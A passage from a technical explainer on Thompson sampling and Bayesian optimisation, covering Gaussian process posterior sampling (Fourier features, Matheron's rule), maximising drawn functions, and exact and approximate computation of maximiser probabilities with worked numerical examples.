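has mean μ and covariance LLᵀ = Σ, so it is an exact joint draw. For two points with means 1.0 and 0.8, standard deviations of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.9, the rows of L are (0.4, 0) and (0.36, 0.174). If the random numbers are −0.5 and 1.5, the drawn values are 0.80 and 0.88, so the experimenter tries point 2. The first random number moves both values in the same direction, which is what makes them correlated.

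This method approximates the domain but samples from the exact distribution. Its weakness is that computing L takes work proportional to M³. With ten settings per input, two inputs give 100 grid points and six give a million, at which size the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial for engineers, therefore recommends grid draws only for domains that a few points can represent accurately.

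Random Fourier features avoid the grid. Many common covariance functions are stationary, which means that k(x, x′) depends only on the difference x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous stationary covariance function is an average of cosine waves over some distribution of frequencies. A computer can therefore approximate a function from the prior, with variance 1, by adding up ℓ random waves:

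g(x) = √(2/ℓ) × Σ w_i cos(ω_i · x + b_i)

The method draws the frequencies ω_i from that distribution and the phases b_i uniformly between 0 and 2π, and keeps them fixed. The weights w_i are independent standard normal variables in the prior. Given the data, their joint posterior is Gaussian and has a simple formula. One draw of the weights gives an explicit function that the computer can evaluate and differentiate at any x.

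The method approximates the covariance function with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√ℓ, so halving the error takes four times as many waves. A more serious failure, variance starvation, appears as data accumulate. Each reading restricts one combination of the weights, so when there are nearly as many readings as waves, the weights have little freedom left to represent uncertainty away from the data. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020) show an example with 2,000 waves and 1,000 readings in which the draws visibly deteriorate away from the data. They explain that cosine waves suit a stationary process, such as the prior, but the posterior is not stationary because it is more certain near the data than elsewhere.

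Wilson and colleagues' remedy is to use the waves only for the prior. They draw a function f₀ from the prior and then correct it to agree with the data:

g(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X) − ε)

Here X is the set of points with readings y, K is the matrix of prior covariances between them, k(x, X) is the row of covariances between x and those points, σ² is the noise variance and ε is a fresh draw of the noise. The last bracket is the difference between the real readings and the readings that f₀ would have given. The method is called pathwise conditioning, and the formula is Matheron's rule, after the geostatistician who presented it in the early 1970s. Astrophysicists later rediscovered it and used it to simulate the universe. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, a 2020 paper, describes the method as sampling before conditioning, rather than after as in the usual approach.

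In the earlier example with an exact measurement of f = 1, suppose the prior draw is −0.3 at the measured point and 0.1 at the neighbour whose covariance with it is 0.9. The draw is 1.3 too low at the measured point, so the correction adds 1.3 there and 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 at the neighbour, raising the value there to 1.27. Over many prior draws, the corrected values at the neighbour have mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, as in the posterior. The correction doesn't change the draw at a distant point whose covariance with the measured point is 0.

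Matheron's rule is exact if the prior draw is exact. On a grid it saves no computation, because drawing from the prior there already takes time cubic in the number of grid points. It is faster to draw the prior function with cosine waves, which represent it well. The correction uses the covariance function itself, so the draws have the correct posterior mean. The remaining error comes from the approximate prior and persists far from the data. After a one-off calculation that takes time cubic in the number of readings, the time needed to evaluate the draw grows only in proportion to the number of points.

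Do and colleagues compared the two approximations on a one-dimensional test function, using 2,000 waves and between 4 and 1,024 readings from only part of the domain. With more readings, the draws from Fourier features alone tended to move further from the exact posterior, while the error of pathwise conditioning stayed small and stable.

Wilson and colleagues tested how this affects Thompson sampling, using functions drawn from known Gaussian process priors. Grid draws were competitive in two dimensions but fell behind in higher ones, partly because they give no gradients to guide the search. Fourier features did well while the waves greatly outnumbered the readings, but once that was no longer true they often did worse than simpler methods. Pathwise conditioning matched or beat the alternatives in every case they tried.

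More recent work has looked for better building blocks than random waves. For a smooth one-dimensional covariance function, Do and colleagues found that the error of Mercer's series expansion shrank by a factor of about three with each added term. With ℓ frequencies, the error was roughly 1/ℓ when they were spread evenly, compared with 1/√ℓ when they were random. The number of terms in the fastest methods multiplies with each added input, and one of these methods is impractical above five inputs, so random waves remain useful in higher dimensions.

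For large data sets, the matrix of covariances between all the readings takes the most computation. *Gaussian Processes Sampling with Sparse Grids under Additive Schwarz Preconditioner* (2024) combines Matheron's rule with an approximation that replaces this matrix with a smaller one, defined on a sparse grid of chosen points.

### Finding the highest point

On a grid, the computer finds the maximiser of the draw by comparing M numbers. On a continuous domain, it has to climb the drawn function using gradients, and may stop at a local peak that is not the highest. Adebiyi, Do and Zhang (*Optimizing Posterior Samples for Bayesian Optimization via Rootfinding*, 2024) explain that finding the highest peak is harder for posterior draws than for scores such as UCB. A score built from the posterior mean and standard deviation is fairly smooth, whereas a draw fluctuates over the whole domain, and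 its number of local peaks grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

The standard remedy is to climb from many starting points and keep the best result, so success depends on where the searches begin. Adebiyi and colleagues choose the starting points using the two parts of Matheron's rule, the prior draw and the correction. The correction is smoother than the prior draw, so adding it usually moves the prior draw's peaks only slightly, at least away from the data. For many common covariance functions, the prior draw is also approximately a product of one-dimensional functions, one for each input. Their method can reliably find all the peaks and troughs of each factor and combine them to get the best peaks of the product without listing every one. It then climbs the posterior draw from the most promising of these peaks and from the measured points where the draw is highest. With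 just one starting point of each kind, it found the global optimum most of the time. In tests with 2 to 16 inputs, it also improved the results of Thompson sampling.

If the search misses the global peak, the experimenter no longer samples from the distribution of the maximiser. Suppose the draw's highest point lies in a well-explored region with probability 70 per cent and in an unexplored one with probability 30 per cent. If the search finds the peak in the unexplored region only half the time and otherwise returns a point in the explored one, the experimenter tests the two regions with probabilities of 85 and 15 per cent. A search that starts only from the best measured points tends to favour explored regions in this way. One that starts from random points tends to favour broad peaks over narrow ones, because more starting points lead to a broad peak.

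A point whose value is close to the draw's maximum can still be far from the maximiser, because two distant peaks may be almost equally high. This matters less for reward than for exact matching, since the chosen point is nearly as good as the best one if the draw is true. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm with a tolerance, so the chosen point need only come within a set amount of the draw's maximum. Adebiyi and colleagues point out that many convergence guarantees in Bayesian optimisation instead assume exact maximisation.

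Even when each function is drawn and maximised exactly, the rule can repeatedly choose points away from the true maximiser. Wang and colleagues construct such cases using noise-free readings of a fixed function with a broad plateau lower than its true maximum. A draw has many chances to rise by luck somewhere on the plateau, and its highest bump there can exceed the drawn values near the true maximiser. Wang and colleagues propose capping each draw at an upper limit computed from a known bound on the function's size and roughness. The cap removes the excessive bumps, but the experimenter no longer matches the original maximiser probabilities.

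When the options are objects such as molecules, there may be too many to list and no gradient to follow, so some researchers train language models to generate candidates directly.

### Sampling the location with particles

Bijl, Schön and colleagues (2016), in *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to Thompson sampling for Bayesian optimization*, keep a large set of candidate points, or particles, whose distribution over the domain should come to resemble that of the maximiser. They therefore don't need to draw a whole function or maximise one.

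The particles start at random positions. In each round, every particle is compared with one or more randomly chosen challengers. The computer draws the values at the particle and its challengers jointly from the posterior, and the point with the highest value takes the particle's place. With one challenger, each joint draw involves only two values. To speed up the process, Bijl and colleagues pick about half of the challengers near existing particles and the rest uniformly from the domain, and use weights to correct for the uneven selection. After several rounds, the experimenter picks a particle at random and takes the next reading there.

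The result is generally not exact. With infinitely many challengers, a single round would give the true distribution, but the computation for each joint draw grows with the cube of the number of challengers. With only one challenger, a particle can keep its place by winning a series of separate contests, whereas the maximiser must beat all the other points in the same draw. In a one-dimensional example with 10,000 particles, the distribution had nearly settled after ten rounds and was slightly more spread out than the true one. Bijl and colleagues say that the method generally errs in this direction.

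The error can also go the other way. For a finite set of points, Bijl and colleagues derive equations for the share of particles each point holds in the limit, when each particle is compared with one uniformly chosen challenger. In the three-point example, points A, B and C hold 54.8, 27.1 and 18.1 per cent of the particles, but their probabilities of being the maximiser are 50.6, 25.5 and 23.9 per cent. C's share is too low because its value is so uncertain. In a single joint draw, a high value for C usually beats both A and B, but the particle method draws C's value again for each comparison, so it has to come out high each time.

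### Several trials at once

An experimenter can often run several trials in parallel, for example on a row of reactors or a cluster of computers. The highest-scoring point under a fixed score such as UCB stays the same until new results arrive, so without some adjustment every machine would test it. With Thompson sampling, the experimenter makes an independent draw for each machine and tests the maximiser of each draw. Wilson and colleagues did this in their tests, running as many parallel trials as there were inputs.

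A batch is more varied when the experimenter is more uncertain. By the proof above, each trial goes to point a with probability w_a, so a batch of q trials includes that point q × w_a times on average. In the three-point example, four independent draws all select the same point about 7 per cent of the time. If A's probability rose to 0.99, all four would select A about 96 per cent of the time.

Testing the same point twice can help when readings are noisy, but without noise the second reading adds nothing. Independent draws don't prevent such repeats, because each is made without regard to the points the other machines are about to test. Choices made in a batch also use older information than choices made one at a time. Neither problem requires changing the rule, which, as Scott notes, is compatible with updating the posterior in batches.

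### When the posterior is approximate

Many models have no exact formula for the posterior. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, a driver reports only whether a recommended route was satisfactory, and the service must infer each road's travel time from those reports. In such cases, a computer can run a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps whose distribution approaches the posterior, and use the state after many steps as the draw. Faster options include a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, and the bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly resampled data. In simulations of the driver problem, regret per trip fell towards zero with both of these faster methods.

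The proof that one draw is enough applies to whatever distribution the computer actually samples. If that distribution is q rather than the posterior, the experimenter plays each arm with the probability that it is the best under q. In a single round, the resulting error in the probability of playing any arm is at most the total variation distance between q and the posterior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

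Over many rounds, an approximation that understates uncertainty can do more harm than one that overstates it. Suppose an arm trails by two standard deviations of the difference, so the probability that it is the maximiser is 2.3 per cent. If the approximation halves that standard deviation, the experimenter plays the arm with probability 0.003 per cent, or about once in 30,000 trials instead of once in 44. If the arm is actually the best, the experimenter may never collect the readings that would show it. Doubling the standard deviation would raise the probability to 16 per cent, which wastes trials but produces the data needed to correct the estimate.

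Experiments in Bayesian optimisation commonly understate uncertainty because they usually estimate the parameters of the covariance function from the data and then treat the estimates as exact. Basu and Ghosh (2017), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, re-estimate these parameters every round and draw functions from a truncated series. They warn that the search can get stuck at a local maximum, especially when the readings are noisy. To guard against this, in each round they choose a point uniformly at random with a small probability ξ and otherwise use the maximiser of the draw. A region's chance of a trial is then ξ times its share of the domain plus (1 − ξ) times the probability that the draw's maximiser lies in it. The search can therefore always return to a region that the approximate posterior has wrongly ruled out, although the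 matching is no longer exact.

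## Why the probability is hard to compute exactly

A single posterior draw is enough to choose the next point, but trial designers who damp Thompson's rule need the maximiser probabilities themselves to work out each treatment's share of patients. Kaddaj, Pin and colleagues (2024), in *Thompson, Ulam, or Gauss?*, re-analyse one such trial, ESET, which tested three drugs for prolonged epileptic seizures. Its designers made each drug's share proportional to √(p × v / (n + 1)), where p is the drug's maximiser probability, v is the posterior variance of its success rate and n is the number of patients treated with it so far.

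Stopping rules also depend on the probability that a treatment is the best. The ESET designers planned to stop early and declare a drug the best if this probability passed 0.975, and Scott ended simulated experiments once the highest probability passed 0.95. Designers also have to check how often they would declare a winner under such a rule when the treatments are equally good. An exact check uses the probability for every possible final result, and a trial with two arms and 200 patients has about 1.4 million possible results.

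Maximiser probabilities can also be used to draw up a shortlist. Suppose a laboratory can test only 20 molecules out of thousands and wants the best one to be among them. Only one molecule can be the best, so the chance that the list contains it is the sum of the listed molecules' maximiser probabilities. The ideal list is therefore the 20 molecules with the highest probabilities. In a test by Menet and colleagues, shortlists chosen by estimated maximiser probability contained the maximiser more often than lists chosen by posterior mean or Thompson sampling.

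Finally, some methods of Bayesian optimisation choose the reading that should reveal most about where the maximiser is. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the maximiser probabilities,

H = Σ w_a ln(1/w_a)

which is 0 when one point is certain to be the maximiser and ln k when k points are equally likely. In the example with points A, B and C, the entropy is about 1.04, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Hennig and Schuler (2011), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, proposed a method of this kind.

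How hard the probabilities are to compute depends mainly on the number of options and on whether their posteriors are independent.

### Two arms with Beta posteriors

Let one arm's success rate have the posterior Beta(a, b) and the other's, independently, Beta(c, d). Cook (2005), in *Exact Calculation of Beta Inequalities*, writes the probability that the first rate is higher as

g(a, b, c, d) = ∫ p(x) F(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1

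where p(x) is the density of Beta(a, b) and F(x) is the probability that a rate with the distribution Beta(c, d) is below x. This integral has no closed form in general, but it has one whenever at least one of the four parameters is a whole number. The simplest case is d = 1. Then F(x) = x^c, so the integral is the average of x^c under Beta(a, b):

g(a, b, c, 1) = Γ(a+b) Γ(a+c) / (Γ(a+b+c) Γ(a))

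Here Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n−1)! at a whole number n.

Scott's example from earlier, Beta(20, 30) against Beta(2, 1), is of this form. Most of the factorials cancel, which gives the exact figure quoted earlier:

(20 × 21) / (50 × 51) = 420/2550 ≈ 16.5 per cent

Scott's estimate of about 18 per cent uses a thousand draws, so its standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and a miss of this size is ordinary sampling error.

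The prior makes a bigger difference here. Scott's Beta parameters are the numbers of successes and failures on each arm. With flat priors, the posteriors would be Beta(21, 31) and Beta(3, 2), and the exact probability would be 19.2 per cent. Miller (2015), in *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing*, warns programmers that their results will be slightly off if they forget to add one to each parameter. Leaving it out here changes the probability by nearly three percentage points, because one arm has only three trials.

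For other whole-number values of d, Cook starts from d = 1 and works upwards. Write B(a, b) for Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a+b), and let

h = B(a+c, b+d) / (B(a, b) B(c, d))

Then raising one parameter by one changes the probability as follows:

| Parameter raised by one | Meaning in a trial | Change in g |
|---|---|---|
| a | success on the first arm | + h/a |
| b | failure on the first arm | − h/b |
| c | success on the second arm | − h/c |
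| d | failure on the second arm | + h/d |

With flat priors on both arms, g is 1/2 and h is B(2, 2) = 1/6. A success on the first arm raises g to 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, as in the first worked example of probability matching. If the next result on that arm is a failure, g falls by 1/6 to 1/2, and if it is a success, g rises by 1/12 to 3/4. A trial statistician can therefore update the probability after each patient with one short calculation. If the two priors are identical, g starts at 1/2 by symmetry, so this works even when no parameter is a whole number. A later note, *Exact calculation of inequality probabilities* (Cook, 2009), lists formulas for several other families of distributions, including the gamma distribution, which suits rates of events such as sales per week.

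### Three or more arms with Beta posteriors

With three arms, a formula still exists, but it is longer. Arm C is the best unless A or B beats it. Subtracting the chances of those two events from 1 counts the cases where both beat C twice, so Miller adds them back:

P(C is best) = 1 − P(A > C) − P(B > C) + P(A > C and B > C)

The two-arm formulas give the middle terms. For the last term, Miller writes the probability that A's rate exceeds x as a sum of α_A simple terms, where α_A is one plus the number of successes on A. This works when A's parameters are whole numbers, and the same is true of B. Multiplying the two sums gives α_A × α_B terms, each of which integrates to a ratio of beta functions.

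For example, in the three-arm table in the previous section, the posteriors after two rounds were Beta(1, 2), Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 1), and the third arm had probability 3/10 of being the best. The first arm beats the third with probability 1/3, and the second beats it with probability 2/3. The double sum has 1 × 2 terms, 1/4 and 1/20, which add to 3/10. The third arm's probability is therefore 1 − 1/3 − 2/3 + 3/10 = 3/10.

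The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of arms. With 100 successes on every arm, the longest sum has 101 terms for two arms, 10,201 for three and about a million for four. For ten arms it would have about 10¹⁸. Miller gives formulas for up to four arms, and Kaddaj and colleagues knew of no published formula for more.

Kaddaj and colleagues avoid the long sums by extending Cook's recurrences to any number of arms. When a patient on arm i responds, the probability that another arm j is the best changes by an amount like Cook's h/a, multiplied by an extra factor. This factor is the probability that an imaginary arm, whose Beta parameters are those of i and j added together, would beat all the remaining arms. With two arms, there are no remaining arms, so the factor is 1 and the rule reduces to Cook's. With more arms, the computer stores such a probability for every subset of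 arms and updates them all after each patient.

The computation per patient grows like k × 2^k, where k is the number of arms. That is 24 for three arms, about 49,000 for twelve and 21 million for twenty. It doesn't increase with the number of patients already treated. In simulations of a version of the ESET trial that updated after every patient, 10,000 trials took under five minutes with the exact method and 21 hours when each probability was estimated from 10,000 random draws. A common shortcut, replacing each Beta posterior with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, took 14 minutes and was less reliable. If the trial also began without a period of equal allocation, the chance of a false finding when all three drugs were equally good was 13.9 per cent with exact probabilities and 18.9 per cent with the shortcut.

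### Any number of independent arms

Independence allows a simpler calculation if a numerical answer will do. The integral for point A in the three-point example extends to any number of arms:

w_a = ∫ p_a(f) ∏_{j≠a} F_j(f) df

where p_a is the posterior density of arm a's expected reward and F_j(f) is the probability that arm j's is below f. The formula holds for any independent continuous posteriors, and Scott uses it for Beta arms.

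The integral has only one variable however many arms there are, so quadrature stays practical. Menet and colleagues also avoid recomputing the whole product for each arm by multiplying all k distribution functions together once at each value of f, then dividing by F_a(f) to remove arm a. With 1,000 arms and 200 values of f, this takes 200,000 evaluations of distribution functions, whereas computing each product separately would take about 200 million.

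### Correlated points

In a Gaussian process, the values at different points are correlated, so the separate probabilities no longer multiply and the product formula fails.

The event that point a is the maximiser consists of k − 1 inequalities, one for each rival. Define the differences

D_j = f_a − f_j for every j ≠ a

Point a is the maximiser if all of these are positive. The differences are jointly Gaussian, with means μ_a − μ_j and covariances

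Cov(D_i, D_j) = Σ_aa − Σ_ai − Σ_aj + Σ_ij

where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the values. An orthant is the generalisation of a quadrant to more dimensions, so w_a is the probability that a Gaussian vector with k − 1 entries falls in the positive orthant. With two points there is a single difference, which gives the familiar formula Φ((μ1 − μ2)/s).

The differences are correlated even when the original values are independent, because they all contain f_a. In the three-point example, C beats A with probability 0.268 and beats B with probability 0.369. Multiplying these gives 0.099, but C's true probability of being the maximiser is 0.239. The two differences have a correlation of 0.89 because C's large uncertainty affects both, so when C beats one point, it usually beats the other too. For A, whose value is almost certain, the correlation is only 0.03, and the product, 0.503, is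 close to the true probability of 0.506.

A few orthant probabilities have exact formulas. For two differences with mean zero and correlation ρ, the probability is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Three independent points with the same mean and variance have ρ = 1/2, so each has probability 1/3 of being the maximiser, as symmetry requires. Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, explain the formula geometrically. Rescaling the variables to be independent turns the quadrant into a wedge, and the probability is the wedge's share of the full circle. Similar results exist for up to five dimensions, but they apply only when the differences have mean zero. This requires the points to have equal posterior means, which is rare after a few readings.

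The standard numerical method, published by Genz in 1992, writes the differences as D = m + Lz, where m contains their means, L is a Cholesky factor of their covariance matrix and z contains independent standard normal variables. Because L is triangular, the first inequality restricts only z₁. For a given z₁, the second inequality restricts only z₂, and so on. The probability at each step is a single value of Φ, and the orthant probability is the average of the product of these values over the z that satisfy the inequalities. The method rewrites this average as an integral over a unit cube and estimates it using points spread evenly through the cube.

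Genz originally reported moderately accurate answers for up to ten variables. Later versions do much better, and Cunningham and colleagues used their results as the ground truth for testing other methods. But they used 500,000 integration points for each probability and found that the estimated errors grew significantly above 100 dimensions. A grid with ten settings for each of three inputs has 1,000 points, and each point requires its own 999-dimensional orthant probability.

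Expectation propagation is faster. It treats each inequality as a factor that equals 1 where the inequality holds and 0 where it doesn't, and replaces each factor with a Gaussian curve. It adjusts each curve in turn so that swapping it for the original factor would leave the approximation's total probability, mean and variance unchanged. Once the curves stop changing, the approximation is a product of Gaussians, which has a simple exact integral. Hennig and Schuler use this method to approximate the maximiser probabilities in their entropy search.

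In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, expectation propagation was ten to a thousand times faster than Genz's method. For box-shaped regions, which include orthants, its errors rarely exceeded 1 per cent. The errors grew as the variables became more strongly correlated, and for general regions with flat sides the answer could be "almost arbitrarily wrong". One cause is that the method partly counts a repeated limit as a new restriction. Cunningham and colleagues computed the probability that two independent standard normal variables both lie between −1 and 1, entering the same limits up to 1,000 times. The repeats left the region unchanged, but the answer fell further and further below the true value. Rotating each copy very slightly, so that no two were identical, didn't fix this.

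On a fine grid, two neighbouring points have almost the same value, so "a beats the first" and "a beats the second" are almost the same inequality. Expectation propagation should therefore lose accuracy as the grid becomes finer. Running it longer doesn't help, because it converges in about ten steps and its answer then stops changing, whereas Genz's method keeps improving as it uses more integration points.

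Correlation also sets a minimum on the work that any exact method must do. In the earlier case of two near-duplicates among otherwise identical, independent points, each near-duplicate has about half the probability of any other point. Finding this pair may require checking every entry of the covariance matrix. Menet and colleagues use this example to show that an unbiased estimate of the probabilities generally takes work at least proportional to k². The fast methods LITE, EST and VAPOR do less work than this by ignoring the correlations.

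### Continuous domains

On a continuous domain, a point x must satisfy infinitely many inequalities to be the optimum, one for every other point. Hennig and Schuler write the probability that it does as an integral over all possible functions. The integrand includes a product of step functions, one for each inequality, which is zero whenever another point has a better value than x.

When x can vary continuously, the probability that any particular x is the maximiser is usually zero. If k evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1, their probabilities of being the maximiser add up to 1, so they average 1/k. Making the grid ten times finer cuts each point's probability to about a tenth, and in the limit it vanishes. Dividing the probability by the spacing between points gives a value that converges to the probability density of the maximiser's location. With 100 points, for example,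 a probability of 0.03 at one of them corresponds to a density of about 3 there. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability that the region contains the maximiser, which allows regions to be compared.

The maximiser's location doesn't always have a density. *Data-efficient Auto-tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2018), a study of industrial controllers that uses entropy search, mentions such exceptions. A simple example is a straight line through the origin whose slope is equally likely to be positive or negative. On the interval from 0 to 1, its maximum is at each end with probability 1/2. Less extreme cases are common, because any function that is still rising at the edge of the domain may have its maximum exactly there. Menet and colleagues computed the probabilities for Gaussian processes on a fine grid and found spikes of this kind at the borders.

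In practice, experimenters return to a finite set of points. A regular grid soon becomes too large as inputs are added, so Hennig and Schuler choose points at random, placing more of them where they matter most to the result. Each point stands for a small region around it, which is narrower where the points are dense. This reduces the number of points, but experimenters must still compute the orthant probability at each one.

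### Counting draws

The most general method is the count mentioned earlier, of how often each point comes out highest in n posterior draws. It works for any posterior that a computer can sample from, handles correlation correctly and estimates all the probabilities at once. Its weakness is random error. For a point with maximiser probability p, the share of draws has standard error

√(p(1−p)/n)

so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For a small p, the error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), which means that what matters is the expected number of times the point comes out highest. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 such draws.

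| Maximiser probability | Relative error with 10,000 draws | Draws needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 900 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 32% | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | about 1 million |

The first rows show why counting is popular in clinical trials, where there are few arms and the probabilities are seldom tiny. Kaddaj and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 draws the average error is at most 0.004, and they found that errors of this size had no detectable effect on a trial's results when only the allocation of patients was affected. The same errors matter more in a stopping rule. If the true probability is 0.974 and the threshold is 0.975, the standard error is about 0.0016, so whether the trial declares a winner could easily depend on chance variation in the draws.

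The last row is typical of Bayesian optimisation. On a grid of 10,000 points, the average maximiser probability is 0.0001. With 10,000 draws, a point with exactly that probability has a 37 per cent chance of never being the highest, which would make its estimated probability zero. A million draws would reduce the relative error to 10 per cent, but each joint draw on the grid takes around 10⁸ operations, and computing the Cholesky factor before the first draw takes around 10¹².

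Menet and colleagues advise even more draws, in proportion to k². They derive this from a general bound that holds for any probability, including those near one half, where the random error is largest. For a point whose probability is close to 1/k, the formula above implies that draws proportional to k are enough to keep the relative error constant as k grows. With k² draws, the relative error at such a point falls to about 1/√k, or 2 per cent on their example grid of 2,500 points. The extra draws also reduce the error at the many points whose probabilities are well below average, but the total work then grows like k⁴.

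*Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints* (2019) gives an algorithm called subset simulation, which can estimate a single small probability with fewer draws than plain counting. It first loosens all the inequalities by the same amount, chosen so that about half of the draws satisfy them. It then samples only from the region that satisfies the loosened inequalities, tightens them until about half of the new draws satisfy them, and repeats until it reaches the original inequalities. The estimate is the product of the fractions of draws that satisfy the inequalities in each round. A probability of 0.0001 takes about 14 rounds. With 1,000 independent draws in each round, the relative error would be about 12 per cent, from 14,000 draws rather than a million. The actual reduction is smaller, because the draws after the first round come from a Markov chain and are not independent.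 The procedure also has to start again for each point, whereas plain counting uses the same draws for all of them.

### Entropy from a limited number of draws

More draws reduce the random error in an estimated entropy, but there is also a systematic error. After n draws, the estimated probability q_a of each point is either zero or at least 1/n. Points with q_a = 0 contribute nothing to the entropy. For every other point, ln(1/q_a) is at most ln n, so

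Σ q_a ln(1/q_a) ≤ ln n × Σ q_a = ln n

The entropy estimate from n draws cannot exceed ln n, whatever the true entropy is. If 10,000 points are equally likely to be the maximiser, the true entropy is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, but an estimate from 1,000 draws is at most 6.91. With 10,000 draws the limit rises to 9.21, but the estimate reaches it only if every point comes out highest exactly once. On average, the estimate is about 8.64. Menet and colleagues point out that nobody knows an unbiased way to estimate entropy from draws alone.

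To score one candidate point, an entropy search has to calculate how the maximiser probabilities would change for each reading the point might give. With 100 candidates and ten possible readings for each, it has to compute 1,000 sets of maximiser probabilities for every real measurement. *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions* (2014) names this repetition as one of the two main difficulties of the approach. The other is that the entropies have no exact formula.

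The systematic error is larger when the true entropy is higher, so it distorts comparisons between candidates. Suppose a reading would rule out half of the 10,000 equally likely points. The true entropy would fall by ln 2, or 0.69, but the average estimate from 1,000 draws would fall only from 6.84 to 6.77, about a tenth as much.

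## Fast approximations to the maximiser probability

An entropy search may need a thousand sets of maximiser probabilities for each real reading, and counting posterior draws is too slow for that on a large grid. Several faster methods approximate the probabilities from the posterior mean and standard deviation at each point, without using the correlations between points.

### Ignoring the correlations

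These approximations all start by replacing the posterior with one that has the same means and standard deviations but no correlations. A point's maximiser probability is then the one-dimensional integral from the previous section instead of an orthant probability. This changes nothing for arms with separate posteriors, but for a Gaussian process it introduces an error that more computation cannot remove.

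The direction of the error follows from Slepian's lemma, a 1962 result about Gaussian vectors. If all the correlations are zero or positive, removing them makes the maximum more likely to exceed any given level, because independent values have more separate chances to come out high. The approximation therefore overestimates the maximum, so it underestimates the probability that a point near a good observation, with a high mean and a small standard deviation, is the maximiser. Menet and colleagues found that the approximate probabilities had roughly the right shape but were too even, and too low near the best observations.

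A finer grid makes the error worse. In the earlier example of a smooth, unexplored region, independent draws at more grid points made the region look more promising. The approximation is safest when the grid is coarse enough that neighbouring points are only weakly correlated, but a coarse grid can miss a narrow peak.

Even the one-dimensional integral is slow to compute on large domains. With k points in the domain, a typical probability is about 1/k. Resolving it takes a number of integration points that grows slightly faster than k, so the total work grows slightly faster than k². The integration points must also be closer together when the smallest standard deviation is small, which happens once some points in the domain have had many readings. The methods below avoid the integral.

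### EST: the expected maximum as a threshold

Wang, Zhou and Jegelka (2015), in *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings*, replace the unknown maximum with a single number m̂, its posterior expectation under independence. Their method, EST, gives point a the score

P(f_a > m̂) × ∏_{j≠a} P(f_j < m̂)

If a's value is above the threshold and all the others are below it, a is the maximiser. The score is therefore a lower bound on the maximiser probability under independence. It leaves out cases where no value exceeds the threshold, or several do. Menet and colleagues rescale the scores to add up to 1 so that they can be used as probabilities.

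In the three-point example, m̂ is about 1.20 and the rescaled scores for A, B and C are 0.05, 0.42 and 0.52. The exact probabilities are 0.506, 0.255 and 0.239, so EST gives A about a tenth of its true probability. C's occasional very high values raise the expected maximum to two standard deviations above A's mean. A is usually the maximiser when all three values are fairly low, and a threshold of 1.20 excludes those cases.

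EST was designed to try the point with the highest score, which here is C, rather than to choose at random as probability matching does. Wang, Zhou and Jegelka prove that an upper confidence bound rule would choose the same point if its multiple of the standard deviation were the smallest value of (m̂ − μ)/σ over all points, which here is 0.87. EST thus sets the multiple automatically, and overestimating the maximum only makes the search explore a little more.

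### F-LITE step by step

Menet and colleagues approximate the distribution function of each point's best rival, which under independence is the product of all the rivals' distribution functions. LITE, short for "Linear-Time Independence-based Estimators", replaces this product with the distribution function of a single Gaussian rival, with mean m_a and standard deviation s_a. The two-point formula then gives

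w_a ≈ Φ((μ_a − m_a)/√(σ_a² + s_a²))

F-LITE, the fast version, sets every s_a to zero and gives all the rivals the same mean, κ. In effect, it treats the maximum as a known number. This is more reasonable with many points, because the highest of many independent values varies less than any one of them. For standard normal values, the standard deviation of the highest is about 0.59 with ten values and 0.35 with a thousand.

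The estimates are now Φ((μ_a − κ)/σ_a), and κ is the number that makes them add up to 1. Their sum falls steadily as κ rises, so there is exactly one solution, and a binary search finds it:

1. Choose a lower limit at which the sum is at least 1 and an upper limit at which it is at most 1.
2. Try the midpoint as κ and compute the sum.
3. If the sum is above 1, make the midpoint the new lower limit. Otherwise make it the new upper limit.
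4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates are precise enough, then rescale them to remove the small remaining error in the sum.

Let z be the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/k. A safe lower starting limit is the smallest mean plus z times the smallest standard deviation, and a safe upper starting limit is the largest mean plus z times the largest standard deviation. In the three-point example, z is 0.43 and the limits are 0.543 and 1.345.

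| Step | κ tried | Sum of the three estimates | New limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 1.36 | 0.944 to 1.345 |
| 2 | 1.144 | 0.48 | 0.944 to 1.144 |
| 3 | 1.044 | 0.85 | 0.944 to 1.044 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 1.11 | 0.994 to 1.044 |
| 5 | 1.019 | 0.98 | 0.994 to 1.019 |

The search converges to κ ≈ 1.014, where the estimates for A, B and C are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26. The estimates are in the right order, but A's is 0.06 too low.

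Each step takes one evaluation of Φ per point. With 10,000 points, 20 steps take 200,000 evaluations, and the computer stores two numbers per point instead of a covariance matrix with 10⁸ entries. The method needs the posterior means and standard deviations before it starts.

The probabilities of exceeding κ add up to 1, so on average one point exceeds κ. F-LITE would be exact if exactly one point always exceeded it. In the example, if the points are independent, none exceeds κ 29 per cent of the time, and two or three do 26 per cent of the time.

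With two points, the equation for κ has an exact solution, and F-LITE's estimate for point 1 is

Φ((μ1 − μ2)/(σ1 + σ2))

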